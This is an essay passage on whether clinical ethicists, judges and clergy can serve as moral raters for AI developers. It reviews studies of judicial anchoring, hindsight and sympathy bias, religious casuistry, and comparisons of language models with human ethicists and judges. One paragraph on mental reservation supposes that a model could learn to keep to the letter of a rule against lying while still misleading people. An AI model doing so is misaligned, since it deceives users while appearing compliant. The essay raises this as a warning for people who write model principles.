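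On average, ethics consultation services in Fox and colleagues' survey recommended a single best course in 46% of cases, described a range of acceptable actions in 50% and made no specific recommendation in 4%. Individual services ranged from never naming a best course to always naming one. Two consultants could therefore agree completely about a case and still write different reports because they understand their role differently.

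The same thing will happen if a developer hires them as raters without settling the question first. One reply might advise the daughter to tell her father tomorrow, and another might suggest that she first find out how much he wants to know. A facilitator might score the two equally, since both respect his right to decide, and mark down only a reply that helps the brother. An expert adviser would rank one above the other. If the rating form doesn't allow ties, the facilitator has to invent a preference, which the developer will record as real.

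Raters also need to know whose opinion the developer wants. *Which opinion should a clinical ethicist give* considers an ethicist whose own view is not widely shared. She can give her own view, give the common one, or give both and let the physician choose. A rater has the same options. If all raters report what they think the profession believes, they will agree more often, but the developer will learn less about how well each of them judges.

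On balance, a facilitator's knowledge is more useful for writing scoring guides than for choosing between replies. Facilitators know what an adviser should ask, whom she should hear from and which options she should rule out, and an author can turn these into items for other people to check. Choosing between two acceptable replies requires the kind of verdict consultants have agreed on least.

### Language models on ethics cases

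Some clinicians now take such questions to a chatbot, so it matters how a model's advice compares with a clinical ethicist's. In BMJ's *Meet your new medical ethicist* (2025), a teacher of medical ethics gave ChatGPT's o3 model a situational judgement test, in which the test-taker reads about a problem at work and picks the best and worst responses. The model's answers were close to those of experienced medical ethicists. It did better than most of the fourth-year medical students, most of the doctors on the teacher's remedial ethics course, and a small group of advisers on medical law.

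This result is less impressive than it sounds because of the comparison groups. Doctors on a remedial ethics course are a weak comparison, and if the ethicists' answers are used as the standard, the test can show that a model resembles the ethicists but not that it judges better. Some of the questions also depend on knowing rules. In one, a doctor lacks the professional indemnity cover that the law requires, and one option is to tell the patient. The model correctly explained that telling the patient does not help, because a patient cannot waive the doctor's legal duty. That is useful, but someone who knew the regulations could have answered without much moral judgment. The model is also well over a year old, and current systems may do better.

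Other studies test models without comparing them with consultants. In a NEJM AI paper described in the University of Miami Miller School of Medicine's *Putting AI to the Test*, a physician, an ethicist and a medical student gave complex medical ethics cases to five models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer versions have since replaced. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* asked five more recent models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer yes or no to 60 dilemmas, three times each. The 900 answers can show how often a model contradicts itself and how often different models disagree, but not which model is right. The yes-or-no format also prevents models from answering that several courses of action are acceptable, as human ethics services do in half their cases.

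A fairer test would give the same cases to working consultants and to models, remove anything that reveals who wrote each answer, and ask patients, relatives, clinicians and ethicists to judge the answers. Some judges should score only whether an answer is acceptable, because the ECQAT results suggest that they would agree on little else. Including cases in which the person asking for advice has left out something important would help show whether consultants and models notice the omission.

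Even this test would favour the models, because a written case supplies most of the facts that a consultant has to find. *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions* quotes the bioethicist Craig Klugman, who worries that clinicians will use AI to avoid a consultation that might give them an unwelcome answer. He says an algorithm is probably easier to ignore than a person who has written in the patient's chart, and is less likely to challenge the person asking. A developer could train a model to challenge people more. But Mrs Ludford's doctors would still type the question, and the model would have only the information about her husband that they chose to give it.

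## How impartial are judges?

If Mrs Ludford's family carried out their threat to sue the hospital, a judge would have to hear both the family and her doctors and explain the decision, which a higher court could overturn. Few people work under so many safeguards against partiality, which makes judges look like good candidates for moral supervision, but experiments on sitting judges show that numbers, outcomes and sympathies they should ignore still influence them, often strongly. Judges seem better at keeping their politics out of how they read a statute, though this skill may not extend to questions outside the law.

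### The safeguards of a court

Lawyers for each side look for weak points in the other's case, so a judge, unlike a rater, regularly hears objections to her first view. Judges often have to write down their reasons, which lets the losing side and other judges check them. They must also withdraw from a case if someone could reasonably question their impartiality. When researchers used a questionnaire to ask judges to decide an invented dispute after reading a confidential conversation, one judge drew an extra box on the form, labelled it "recuse self" and ticked it.

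Appeals could teach judges something about their mistakes, but they affect few decisions. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007), in *Blinking on the Bench*, cite estimates for US federal trial courts, where parties appealed about 20% of cases and appeals courts reversed about 16% of the decisions they reviewed:

0.20 × 0.16 = 0.032

Higher courts overturned about three decisions in a hundred. They also defer to the trial judge on many points, including most findings of fact. A judge learns from a reversal that other judges read the law differently, but not how the family in the case fared afterwards. This feedback falls well short of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trustworthy intuition.

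Most of these safeguards come from the court rather than the judge. A judge hired by a developer to compare replies would work without lawyers or an appeals court, and probably without written reasons. Experiments in which judges read a short case alone resemble this rating work quite closely, though they are a poor imitation of a trial.

### Anchors

Law professors Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski and federal magistrate judge Andrew Wistrich have run many such experiments at training conferences for judges. Before giving a talk, they hand out a few invented cases. The judges answer anonymously, without knowing that some colleagues have received a slightly different version. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), they tested 167 federal magistrate judges for five common errors and found all five, though the judges seemed somewhat less prone than lay people to two of them.

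One of the five errors is anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie illustrate it by asking whether the average law review article published in 2012 had more or fewer than 11,432,839 words. The figure is absurd, but thinking about it is still likely to affect a reader's estimate.

In one experiment on anchoring, judges decided how much to award a teacher who had lost his right arm in a collision with a delivery truck. Some learned how much his lawyer had demanded during failed settlement talks. Judges may not use what the parties say in such talks, and the researchers reminded them of this in the questionnaire. The researchers ran the experiment once with a low demand and once with a high one, each time with a separate comparison group.

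| Demand in the settlement talks | Judges | Average award | Middle half of the awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | 47 | $1,396,000 | $366,000 to $1,500,000 |
| $175,000 | 53 | $612,000 | $250,000 to $750,000 |
| None stated | 37 | $808,000 | $325,000 to $1,000,000 |
| $10 million | 38 | $2,210,000 | $575,000 to $3,000,000 |

The low demand cut the average award by more than half, and the high one nearly tripled it. Judges also disagreed a good deal when they saw no demand. In the first comparison group, a quarter awarded $366,000 or less and another quarter awarded at least $1.5 million, four times as much for the same injury. Some disagreement is understandable because there is no formula for valuing an arm, but the man's compensation would depend heavily on which judge he got.

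Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) had German legal professionals roll dice to set the prosecutor's demand in a shoplifting case. The dice were loaded to give a low or a high number, and those who rolled the high number proposed longer sentences. A lawyer's demand might reflect how badly the client has suffered, but these numbers had no bearing on the case. A developer who shows raters a provisional score, whether from a colleague or a model, should expect the raters' own scores to move toward it.

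### Statistics and hindsight

One of the two errors that judges seemed to make less often than lay people is confusing the chance that carelessness will lead to an accident with the chance that an accident was due to carelessness. In the test case, a barrel falls from a warehouse and injures someone. Workers secure barrels carelessly once in a thousand times. A badly secured barrel falls 90% of the time, and a well secured one falls 1% of the time. The task is to judge how likely it is that carelessness caused this fall.

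careless, and the barrel falls: 0.001 × 0.90 = 0.00090
careful, and the barrel falls: 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.00999
share of falls due to carelessness: 0.00090 / (0.00090 + 0.00999) = 0.083

The answer is about 8%, because careful work is so much more common than careless work. Given four ranges to choose from, about 40% of the judges chose the correct one and about 40% chose the highest. According to Guthrie and colleagues, fewer than 20% of doctors got a nearly identical medical problem right.

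Judges did worse when they had to disregard an outcome they knew. They read about a prisoner who had knowingly filed a hopeless claim, so a trial court had barred him from suing again without permission. Each judge then learned how the prisoner's appeal had supposedly ended, and said which of three outcomes had been most likely beforehand.

| Outcome of the appeal | Chosen as most likely by judges told it had happened | Chosen by judges told of another outcome |
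|---|---|---|
| Penalty upheld | 81.5% | 40.4% and 27.8% |
| Penalty cancelled | 51.9% | 21.1% and 11.1% |
| Milder penalty ordered | 38.6% | 7.4% and 20.4% |

The first column adds up to 172%, but it would add up to about 100% if hindsight had made no difference. The same error could affect anyone who writes evaluation cases from real events. If the daughter told her father and he died in distress, a rater who knows this will probably think the advice to tell him was worse than it looked at the time.

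The judges did resist hindsight bias in another experiment. In the scenario, a police officer smelled what he took to be methamphetamine in a parked car. Some judges decided whether to grant a search warrant, and others decided whether to admit what he found when he searched without one. Detailed rules govern what justifies a search, so the judges may have had more to rely on than their impressions.

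### Evidence that judges have agreed to ignore

Judges often see evidence before ruling it inadmissible. In one experiment, a consultant claimed that a film studio had promised him a producer credit. Of the 45 judges who saw only admissible evidence, 25 (56%) found in his favour. Other judges also read a conversation in which he admitted to his lawyer that he had never asked for the credit. Of the 24 who ruled this conversation confidential, and so had to disregard it, 7 (29%) found in his favour.

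Something similar happened in a sexual assault case. Of the judges who knew nothing about the woman's sexual history, 27 of 55 (49%) convicted the defendant. Of those who read about it and ruled it inadmissible, 7 of 35 (20%) did. These comparisons leave out judges who admitted the disputed evidence, so the groups are no longer strictly random. But the judges who excluded the evidence probably thought it less relevant than the judges who admitted it did, so the comparisons may well understate its effect on judges in general.

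Guthrie and colleagues think that judges, like other people, decide mainly by intuition and sometimes correct themselves. They tested this by giving 252 Florida trial judges the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. The judges averaged 1.23 out of 3, between students at Michigan (1.18) and Harvard (1.43). About 31% got every puzzle wrong and 15% got every one right. Only 28% solved the bat-and-ball problem. Judges who gave its obvious wrong answer thought, on average, that 91% of their colleagues would get it right, while those who solved it thought 65% would. The figures leave out 43 judges who didn't answer all three puzzles and may have found them harder.

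### Sympathy for one of the parties

The same team also tested whether judges read the law differently when they like one of the parties. Between 2008 and 2013, they gave judges cases that posed the same legal question but involved different people.

| Question for the judge | More sympathetic version | Less sympathetic version | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does pasting a fake visa into a real passport count as forging an identity card? (491 judges) | A father earning money for his daughter's liver transplant: 44% said yes | A man whom a drug cartel had hired to track down a thief: 60% said yes | 16 |
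| Does a doctor's statement obtained after an arrest excuse possession of marijuana? (134 judges) | An accountant of 55, dying of cancer: 84% dropped the charge | An unemployed man of 19 with mild seizures and a record: 54% dropped it | 30 |
| May a city strip-search everyone it jails? (106 judges) | A student arrested at a protest: 84% ruled against the city | An armed robber: 50% ruled against it | 34 |
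| Should bankruptcy cancel a card debt that the debtor knew she or he could never repay? (198 judges) | The debtor was caring for a sick mother: 52% cancelled it | The debtor was on a spring-break holiday: 32% cancelled it | 20 |

Most judges would have ruled the same way in both versions of the visa case. Assuming no judge was harsher on the father than on the cartel's man, about one in six would have ruled differently depending on who the defendant was. A fifth experiment, on a drug test at work, found a gap of 11 points between heroin and marijuana, but chance could explain it (p = 0.08). In a sixth, 371 state judges set punitive damages against a man who had secretly dumped toxic waste in a lake. The median award was $1 million when he came from the judges' own state and $1.5 million when he didn't.

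Experience on the bench did not appear to make judges less susceptible to sympathy. In the visa case, the gap was 13 points among new judges and 16 among experienced ones. The results for specialisation were mixed. Canadian judges who heard mainly criminal cases treated the two marijuana users almost identically, but New York criminal judges showed a gap of 43 points. The more sympathetic party did not always do better. When the researchers gave an earlier version of the strip-search case to appeals judges in Ohio, a nun did slightly worse than the armed robber, though the difference was not significant.

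In *Why Choose?*, Maroney accepts that likes and dislikes can sway rulings that should depend only on the law, but she rejects the idea that judges must choose between emotion and reason. She says that the experiments do not address the wider role of emotion in judging. This matters for moral supervision because facts that are irrelevant under a statute may be morally relevant. The law on forgery has no exception for desperate fathers, yet most people would judge the father less harshly than the cartel's man, and with good reason. A rater should therefore ignore the father's motive when deciding whether a reply breaks a written rule, but consider it when deciding what he deserves.

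The strip-search experiment also suggests a way to reduce the effect of sympathy. Some judges read that the student or the robber was suing on behalf of everyone the city had searched. The gap between the two then fell from 34 points to 14, probably because judges thought more about other prisoners, although the evidence for the drop is borderline (p = 0.07). A developer could similarly remind raters that the model will apply the same standard to thousands of other users. *Implicit Bias in Judicial Decision Making* (Wistrich and Rachlinski, 2017) lists training and auditing among the possible remedies for bias. Auditing raters would be easier than auditing courts, since a developer can send different people the same case with one irrelevant detail changed.

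### The hungry judges

The best-known evidence against judges' impartiality comes from Israeli parole hearings. Danziger and colleagues (2011) found that judges granted parole more often at the start of a session than towards its end, and that the rate rose again after a break for food. Many readers concluded that a prisoner's freedom depended on when the judge had last eaten. If this were true, AI developers would also have to consider whether the timing of breaks affects their raters' judgments.

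The conclusion holds only if prisoners with strong and weak cases come up equally often at every point in the session. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard found that the order of hearings was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer tended to come last in a session, and they were also less likely to get parole. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they took representation into account.

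Glöckner then showed by simulation that sensible planning could produce much of the pattern. Suppose, using invented numbers, that refusing parole takes five minutes and granting it takes ten, because the judge has to set conditions. With six minutes left before lunch, a judge who doesn't want to run over will put off a likely release and hear a likely refusal instead. The last decision before lunch will then usually be a refusal, and the first one afterwards will more often be a release, even if hunger has no effect on the judge's decisions.

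These criticisms mean that we can't use the parole records to determine whether tired or hungry judges decide worse than rested ones, or how much worse, though they don't rule out an effect. The conference experiments are less famous but more trustworthy on this point, because the researchers randomly assigned which version each judge read.

### Politics

Judges' politics matter most in appeals courts. Sunstein and colleagues compared the votes of US appeals judges appointed by Democratic and Republican presidents. In many politically contested areas of law, Democratic appointees voted for the liberal side more often, though in some areas the two groups hardly differed. Appeals judges usually sit in panels of three, and they tended to vote more moderately when they sat with appointees of the other party. A developer who uses small panels of raters might see the same effect, and could therefore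 include raters with different politics on each panel.

Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) also documented wide disparities between judges in US asylum cases, so an applicant's chances depend partly on who hears the case. Not all of this disparity is political, since judges can also differ in how readily they believe a frightened witness. In their review, Harris and Sen (2019) find that ideology is related to judges' decisions, particularly on contested issues. *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017) concludes that several factors outside the law influence judges.

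Studies of real appeals court votes overrepresent cases in which competent judges could disagree, because litigants tend to settle when the law is clear. A judge who has to choose between two defensible readings may have only her values to rely on. In the sympathy experiments, where most participants were trial judges, the judges' political party made no significant difference to their rulings on the visa, the strip search or the card debt. But an earlier study by the same team found that party did influence how willing bankruptcy judges were to cancel debts.

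Kahan and colleagues (2016) tested whether judges can set aside their cultural values when they interpret the law. They gave judges, lawyers, law students and members of the public ambiguous statutes to interpret, and varied the details so that people with different values would want different results. Members of the public tended to read the statute in the way that gave the result they wanted. Judges with opposing values mostly agreed with one another, and so did lawyers. Law students were nearly as partisan as the public.

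This is the best evidence in judges' favour, but it also shows a limit to their skill. The same judges were divided along cultural lines about climate change and marijuana legalisation, much as the public was. Judges therefore seem to have learned from legal training and practice to read a statute without taking sides, but not to approach every contested question that way. Kahneman and Klein would call this fractionated expertise. It suggests judges would be better at deciding whether a reply about abortion follows a developer's written principle than at deciding what the principle should be.

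### Applying the law and judging right from wrong

Even a perfectly impartial judge answers a different question from a moral adviser, because a judge has to say what the law requires, and the law may be unjust or may not cover the matter. Some American judges before the Civil War detested slavery but still returned people who had escaped, because they believed the law required them to. They could have applied the law impartially and still done something terrible.

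In the case of the dying father, a judge could warn the son that a court may set aside a will if someone obtained it by deceit. That is a good reason to reject his plan. But the law generally does not govern whether or how a daughter gives her father bad news, and a judge has no special training in making that decision or in breaking bad news.

Law is closer to morality in some areas than in others. Statutes and precedents often use terms such as "reasonable", "good faith" and "best interests", which judges can't apply without weighing people's interests. Family judges do this when they decide where a child should live. A constitution for an AI model is full of similar terms. People who have spent years applying vague standards to particular cases could help a developer notice where two principles conflict, or where a rule would give an absurd result.

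### Language models on the bench

Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 US federal judges a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. They varied whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic. How sympathetic the defendant seemed had no legal bearing on the appeal, yet it influenced the judges' decisions, while precedent had no detectable effect. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy but not the defendant's character. Only about eight judges saw each of the four versions, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the result weakens one of the main arguments for judges, that they have to give reasons, because this duty doesn't help much if the reasons leave out what influenced the decision.

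In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model followed precedent closely, and the defendant's sympathetic or unsympathetic portrayal did not affect its decisions. The judges had done the opposite. Law students given the same appeal had also decided more like the model. Posner and Saran tried to prompt the model to decide more like a judge but failed.

The Washington Post column reproduced in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* suggests that the difference shows either how fallible human judges are or how wise. If the law is clear, fallibility is the more plausible explanation, because a war criminal should not win an appeal by being likeable. Wisdom would be a more convincing explanation if the judges had seen that following precedent would be unjust in this case. But the defendant's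 sympathetic traits had no bearing on the legal issue, and the judges didn't cite them as a reason for departing from precedent, so the experiment is weak evidence of wisdom.

One case and one model also can't establish how AI systems judge in general. Running a model many times shows how consistent it is but doesn't add independent judges. GPT-4o is old by now, and newer models may respond differently to precedent and sympathy. Some legal scholars consider language models too unreliable for judges to use even for interpreting a contract.

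In the lecture described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said that AI models already influence legal decisions but are unlikely to replace judges soon. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a blog post under Posner and Saran's names about the experiment, argues that AI should support human judgment instead of replicating it. According to a note on the post, Claude wrote it.

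A model that treats the desperate father and the cartel's man alike applies the forgery statute correctly, and a developer could use it to check whether replies break a written rule. The daughter needs a different kind of help from an assistant, because there is no precedent for what she should tell her father, and the answer depends heavily on what sort of man he is.

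## What can clergy and religious traditions offer?

Rabbis, unlike judges, have several precedents for what the daughter should tell her father. In the *Shulchan Aruch*, a sixteenth-century code of Jewish law, Joseph Karo wrote that nobody should tell a sick man that a relative has died, in case the news unhinges him. He also wrote that visitors should remind a sick man to see to his affairs, including any money he has lent or borrowed. A rabbi would have to decide whether a bankrupt business is more like a death in the family or an unsettled debt, and it looks more like a debt once there is a new will to sign.

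A religious tradition can supply worked cases like these, a method for applying them to new questions, or a person whom believers accept as an authority. Developers can use one without the others. For example, an atheist can turn Karo's two cases into evaluation questions, and a priest who compares AI replies may make little use of his church's methods. Some developers already ask for such help. About 15 religious thinkers met Anthropic in late March 2026, according to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*.

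### A rabbi on hunting

For more than a thousand years, rabbis have answered questions about Jewish law in letters called responsa. In the eighteenth century, Ezekiel Landau, the chief rabbi of Prague, received a question about a rich man who owned villages and forests and wanted to know whether he could hunt there for sport.

Landau first looked for a rule against hunting for sport. Jewish law forbids people to torment animals, but earlier rabbis had held that this rule does not cover killing an animal or using it for a human need. Another rule forbids pointless destruction, but hunters use the skins. Landau then considered what sort of person hunts. The notable hunters in the Hebrew Bible are Nimrod and Esau, neither of them a model to follow, and he could not see how a Jew could kill a living creature merely to pass the time. Finally, hunting is dangerous, and people have a duty to protect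 their own lives. A poor man may take that risk to earn a living, but a rich man does not need to. Landau concluded that such a man should not hunt for sport.

After finding no rule against hunting, Landau asked whether it was a decent thing to do. A judge would probably not have gone on to that second question, which is closer to what people ask an AI assistant. Later rabbis can cite Landau's answer, limit it or reject it. Bar-Ilan University in Israel keeps a searchable database of about 100,000 responsa, though many concern ritual matters that would mean little to most users.

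### A mufti on fertility treatment

A fatwa is a legal opinion that a Muslim scholar, or mufti, gives in answer to a question. A Sunni mufti usually starts from the Quran and reports of what Muhammad said and did. He then considers what earlier scholars agreed on, and reasons by analogy where these sources do not settle the question.

None of the sources of Islamic law mentions in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Egypt's grand mufti, Gad al-Haqq, ruled on it in 1980, two years after the first IVF birth. Muslims may seek treatment for illness, and he held that a couple may treat infertility. But Islamic law also protects lineage, so that children know who their parents are, and forbids adultery partly for that reason. He therefore allowed doctors to fertilise a wife's egg with her husband's sperm and return it to her womb. He forbade the use of another man's sperm by analogy with adultery, since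 both bring a stranger into the marriage and confuse the child's parentage.

In the late 1990s, however, the Shia jurist Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, permitted donors on certain conditions, reasoning that there is no adultery without unlawful physical contact. The two jurists accepted the same rule about adultery but disagreed about what makes it wrong, and so about how closely using a donor resembles it. A fatwa does not bind people as a court's judgment does, and a couple can often consult another mufti. They can look for one who understands their situation, though they can also keep asking until they get the answer they want.

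### Casuists on half-truths

Catholic casuists, whose method flourished in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, started with a case that nobody disputed, changed a circumstance, and asked whether the verdict still held. For example, everyone agreed that a man who lies to cheat a customer does wrong, and that a priest must not reveal what he hears in confession. The casuists could then ask what the priest should say if a magistrate asks him directly about a confession.

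Some casuists answered with "mental reservation", in which a speaker silently finishes a misleading sentence. In the 1580s the Spanish canon lawyer Martín de Azpilcueta considered a man who had told a woman "I take you as my wife" without meaning it. Azpilcueta thought that if a judge asked whether the man had said the words, the man could answer no, adding in his head that he had not said them sincerely. Each step away from the clear case is small, but the reasoning ends up allowing a man to deceive a court about a promise of marriage. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the claim that someone who swears to such a statement neither lies nor commits perjury.

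By the same reasoning, the daughter could not tell her father "the business is doing well" and silently add "or it was last year". Many casuists still allowed evasions that a listener could see through, such as a servant's "he is not at home". The episode is a useful warning for anyone writing principles for a model, because a model might also learn to follow the wording of a rule against lying and still mislead people.

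### Quakers and silence

Quakers have no binding creed, and many of their meetings have no clergy. People sit in silence until someone feels moved to speak. A Quaker who faces a hard decision can ask a few others to form a "clearness committee". Its members may ask honest questions but not give advice, and the person who asked for help still makes the decision. Members might ask the daughter what she thinks her father really wants to know when he asks about the business.

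Whole communities of Quakers also decide without a vote, by waiting until they are broadly united. In 1688 a few Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, protested in writing against slavery. Other meetings referred the protest to higher ones without acting on it. The Philadelphia Yearly Meeting did not bar its members from owning slaves until 1776. That was early by the standards of the time, but the 88-year delay shows how much this method can harm people who have no part in the decision.

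### Agreeing on the case but not the reason

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin came to admire casuistry in the mid-1970s, when he worked with a US commission on research ethics. Congress wanted the commission's eleven members to recommend when researchers could experiment on people, including children and prisoners. Five were scientists, and the rest were lawyers, theologians and other non-scientists. In *Equity and Principles* (1982), Toulmin recalls that the members came close to agreement on almost every recommendation, though many onlookers had expected them to disagree, provided they took one difficult kind of case at a time and compared it with easier ones. They disagreed only when they explained their verdicts, because the Catholics appealed to Catholic principles and the humanists to humanist ones.

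Toulmin concluded that the commission's members were surer of their verdicts than of the principles supposedly behind them. He and Albert Jonsen, one of those members, later built a theory on this in *The Abuse of Casuistry*. They argued that moral understanding lies mainly in recognising typical examples of kindness, cruelty and the like, which even a small child can do.

The story is weaker evidence than it first appears. It is one participant's recollection of one committee. The members had a reason to compromise because they had to produce a report, and nobody can calculate a kappa without their separate verdicts from before the discussions. They were also Americans familiar with the same institutions, who probably had more in common than a rabbi in Jerusalem and a Buddhist monk in Myanmar. And they did eventually agree on some principles. Their Belmont Report names three: respect for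 persons, beneficence and justice. The National Academies describe these as the basis for the commission's recommendations. Beauchamp, a philosopher who helped to draft the report, notes that the commission had struggled with principles since 1974. Its members may have disagreed about ultimate foundations while sharing these mid-level principles.

Toulmin also contrasts the commission with the public debate on abortion, where he thinks appeals to absolute principles have produced deadlock. But people may appeal to principle because they already disagree about the case. Interviews with seminary students show the opposite pattern to the commission's. Duke University's *Room for conversation* summarises how the students disagreed about same-sex relationships even though both sides appealed to the same kinds of authority, including scripture and God's design.

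A developer could still use the commission's procedure. Raters of several faiths could each judge a case alone, then compare it with easier cases, and give their reasons last. If a Catholic, a Muslim and a humanist agree that the son must not hide the bankruptcy until the will is signed, an evaluation author can use that verdict without deciding whose theory is right.

### How clergy score on a test of moral reasoning

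There is little research on how clergy make moral judgments, and most of it is old. Much of it uses the Defining Issues Test (DIT), which the psychologist James Rest based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes three ways of thinking about moral problems. People who think in terms of personal interest ask what they and those close to them stand to gain or lose. Those who think in terms of maintaining norms appeal to law, authority or established practice. "Postconventional" thinkers base duties on shared ideals that are open to debate.

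In the standard version, people read six dilemmas, each followed by a list of considerations, and rank the four they find most important. The top choice earns 4 points, the next 3, then 2 and 1. The P score is the percentage of points that go to postconventional considerations:

points available = 6 × (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 60
P = 100 × postconventional points / 60

A person's P score is the percentage of their points that they give to postconventional considerations. Adults in general average about 40. By Rest's norms, students at a liberal Protestant seminary score about 60, close to doctoral students in philosophy and political science. *A study of stages of moral development among the full time leadership* tested 67 full-time clergy in the Church of the Brethren, a small Protestant denomination, and found an average P score of 52.3. It classifies 95.5% of them as conventional and none as postconventional,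 but this poor result depends largely on how the study sorted people into stages.

Richards (1991), in *The Relation between Conservative Religious Ideology and Principled Moral Reasoning*, reviewed earlier research and found that the more extremely conservative believers tended to score below average in principled moral reasoning, while moderate conservatives and liberals did not. Extreme conservatives may reason less well, or the test may mark them down for their beliefs.

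In one dilemma, a dying woman in great pain asks her doctor for a fatal dose of medicine. One consideration that respondents can rank is whether only God should decide when a life ends. The Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *About the DIT* describes a separate religious orthodoxy score that uses this item. A Catholic who ranks it first loses at most 4 of the 60 points that count toward her P score, which lowers the score by 100 × 4 / 60 = 6.7, so this item alone can't explain a large gap.

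Rest and colleagues treat an appeal to the established will of God as maintaining norms, like an appeal to the law. They exclude fundamentalist ethics from postconventional thinking because its followers deny that their version of God's will is open to scrutiny, but other religious ideals can qualify. That distinction is defensible, but a ranking exercise can't apply it well. It would give the same score to Landau, who cited scripture and expected other rabbis to argue with him, and to a man who cited the same verse to end an argument.

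Some critics even claim that the DIT simply measures political liberalism. In *Individual Moral Judgment and Cultural Ideologies*, Narvaez, Getz and colleagues (1999) reply that the two overlap but are not identical. They cite 37 significant associations between the DIT and liberal attitudes, mostly correlations between 0.4 and 0.6, so politics accounts for roughly 16% to 36% of the variation in scores. They also compared members of a liberal and a conservative congregation in Minnesota. Among 96 people, a combination of P scores, religious beliefs and political identity correlated at 0.79 with opinions on issues such as abortion and free speech.

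The prediction is impressive, but it does not show that high scorers judge better. Answers supporting civil liberties earned higher marks on the questionnaire, and its author had chosen the controversial statements that best separated a civil-liberties group from one that backed such rights selectively. The participants were also ordinary churchgoers, and the researchers dropped 71 of the 167 people who replied, most of them over 60, for incomplete or inconsistent answers.

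The DIT may also be a poor way to compare priests with philosophers. According to the Center, Rest anchored the top of its scale to professionals in political science and philosophy because they scored highest, so a developer who made this comparison would be using a test calibrated on the philosophers. The DIT can show which reasons clergy prefer from a list, but not how often they agree on a verdict or whether the verdict is sound. There seems to be no good evidence on either point.

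### Seminarians in a hurry

The most famous study of future clergy concerns what they do. Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to another building and record a short talk. Some were to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite pass an injured man and a Samaritan stops to help. Others were to speak about jobs for seminary graduates. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed and groaned. The researchers had told some students that they were late. The published percentages and averages imply these numbers:

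| Hurry | Students | Offered help |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| Intermediate | 22 | 10 (45%) |
| High | 10 | 1 (10%) |

The topic of the talk made no significant difference, and some students on their way to talk about the Samaritan stepped over the man. But the study was too small to rule out a large benefit from thinking about the parable. Ten of the 19 students who were to discuss it helped, compared with 6 of the other 21, a difference of 24 percentage points with a 95% interval from about −6 to 54.

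The study also had no comparison group from outside the seminary, so it can't show whether future clergy are more or less helpful than other people. It doesn't show that the students judged badly, either. Some said afterwards that in their hurry they hadn't realized the man might need help, and others seemed anxious because someone was waiting for them. Raters working under time pressure may similarly miss a detail in a message that they would have thought important if they had noticed it.

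A less famous result may matter more for giving advice. A few students refused to leave the man even after he said he had taken his medicine and only needed to rest. Some wanted to buy him coffee or tell him about Christ. Among the 16 who helped, those with more orthodox beliefs were more likely to refuse to leave (r = 0.63). That figure is unreliable with so few people, but it is a familiar fault that an adviser with a ready answer can stop listening. Such an adviser would serve the daughter badly, even if he meant well.

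### Pastors and their parties

Clergy in the United States are also divided politically. Malina and Hersh (2021), in *The Politics of 130,000 American Religious Leaders*, matched Christian and Jewish clergy from 40 denominations with public voter records. Denomination predicted pastors' party registration well but congregants' poorly. Clergy also appear to be more partisan than their congregants, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *How does your pastor vote*. HuffPost's *The More Liberal A Congregation Is, The More Women* reports that the original list had 186,000 names, so about 30% went unmatched, and those clergy could differ from the rest.

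Party registration doesn't measure moral judgment, and a Republican priest and a Democratic one might give the daughter the same advice. On abortion or immigration, however, a developer who recruited clergy from two or three denominations could unintentionally end up with a one-sided panel. Adding members of the same congregations would help, since their politics are more mixed than their clergy's.

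### Should a developer defer to religious authority?

The best argument for deferring to religious traditions is that they draw on long experience. Generations of rabbis, muftis and confessors have dealt with sickness, debt and family quarrels, and later scholars could drop advice that turned out badly. But advice can also survive because authorities punished those who questioned it. And if a hundred scholars all follow one respected teacher, their agreement is weaker evidence than a hundred independent judgments would be.

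Individual clergy also have experience that most potential raters lack. A parish priest may sit with a dying man, bury him, and see his widow every week for ten years. He therefore gets more feedback on his advice than a hospital ethicist, who rarely sees a family again. This feedback is still biased, because people he advised badly may have left the parish. It also doesn't settle normative questions.

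A third reason to trust clergy is that they answer to a community, though how well this protects people varies. Some congregations can dismiss their minister, which gives ministers a reason to be careful but may also keep them from giving unwelcome advice. Catholic parishioners generally can't dismiss a priest, and for decades many bishops moved priests who had abused children to new parishes instead of reporting them. Even where accountability works well, clergy answer to their own members, who are a small part of an AI system's users.

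Traditions have also made terrible moral errors. In 1866 the Holy Office, the Vatican's authority on doctrine, stated that slavery was not in itself contrary to natural or divine law. Defenders can reply that philosophers made the same mistake, and that religious believers led much of the campaign against slavery. The Second Vatican Council condemned slavery in 1965. This history is good evidence that religious traditions can improve, but it gives developers little reason to defer to them. A developer who had deferred to the Holy Office in 1866 would have been wrong about slavery, and nobody can be sure which present teachings are similarly mistaken.

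A model can't simply defer to religious traditions, because they conflict. It can't follow both Gad al-Haqq and Khamenei on donor sperm, for example. Agreement between traditions carries some weight, but less than the number of religions that agree would suggest. Judaism, Christianity and Islam share stories, texts and centuries of argument, so their verdicts aren't independent.

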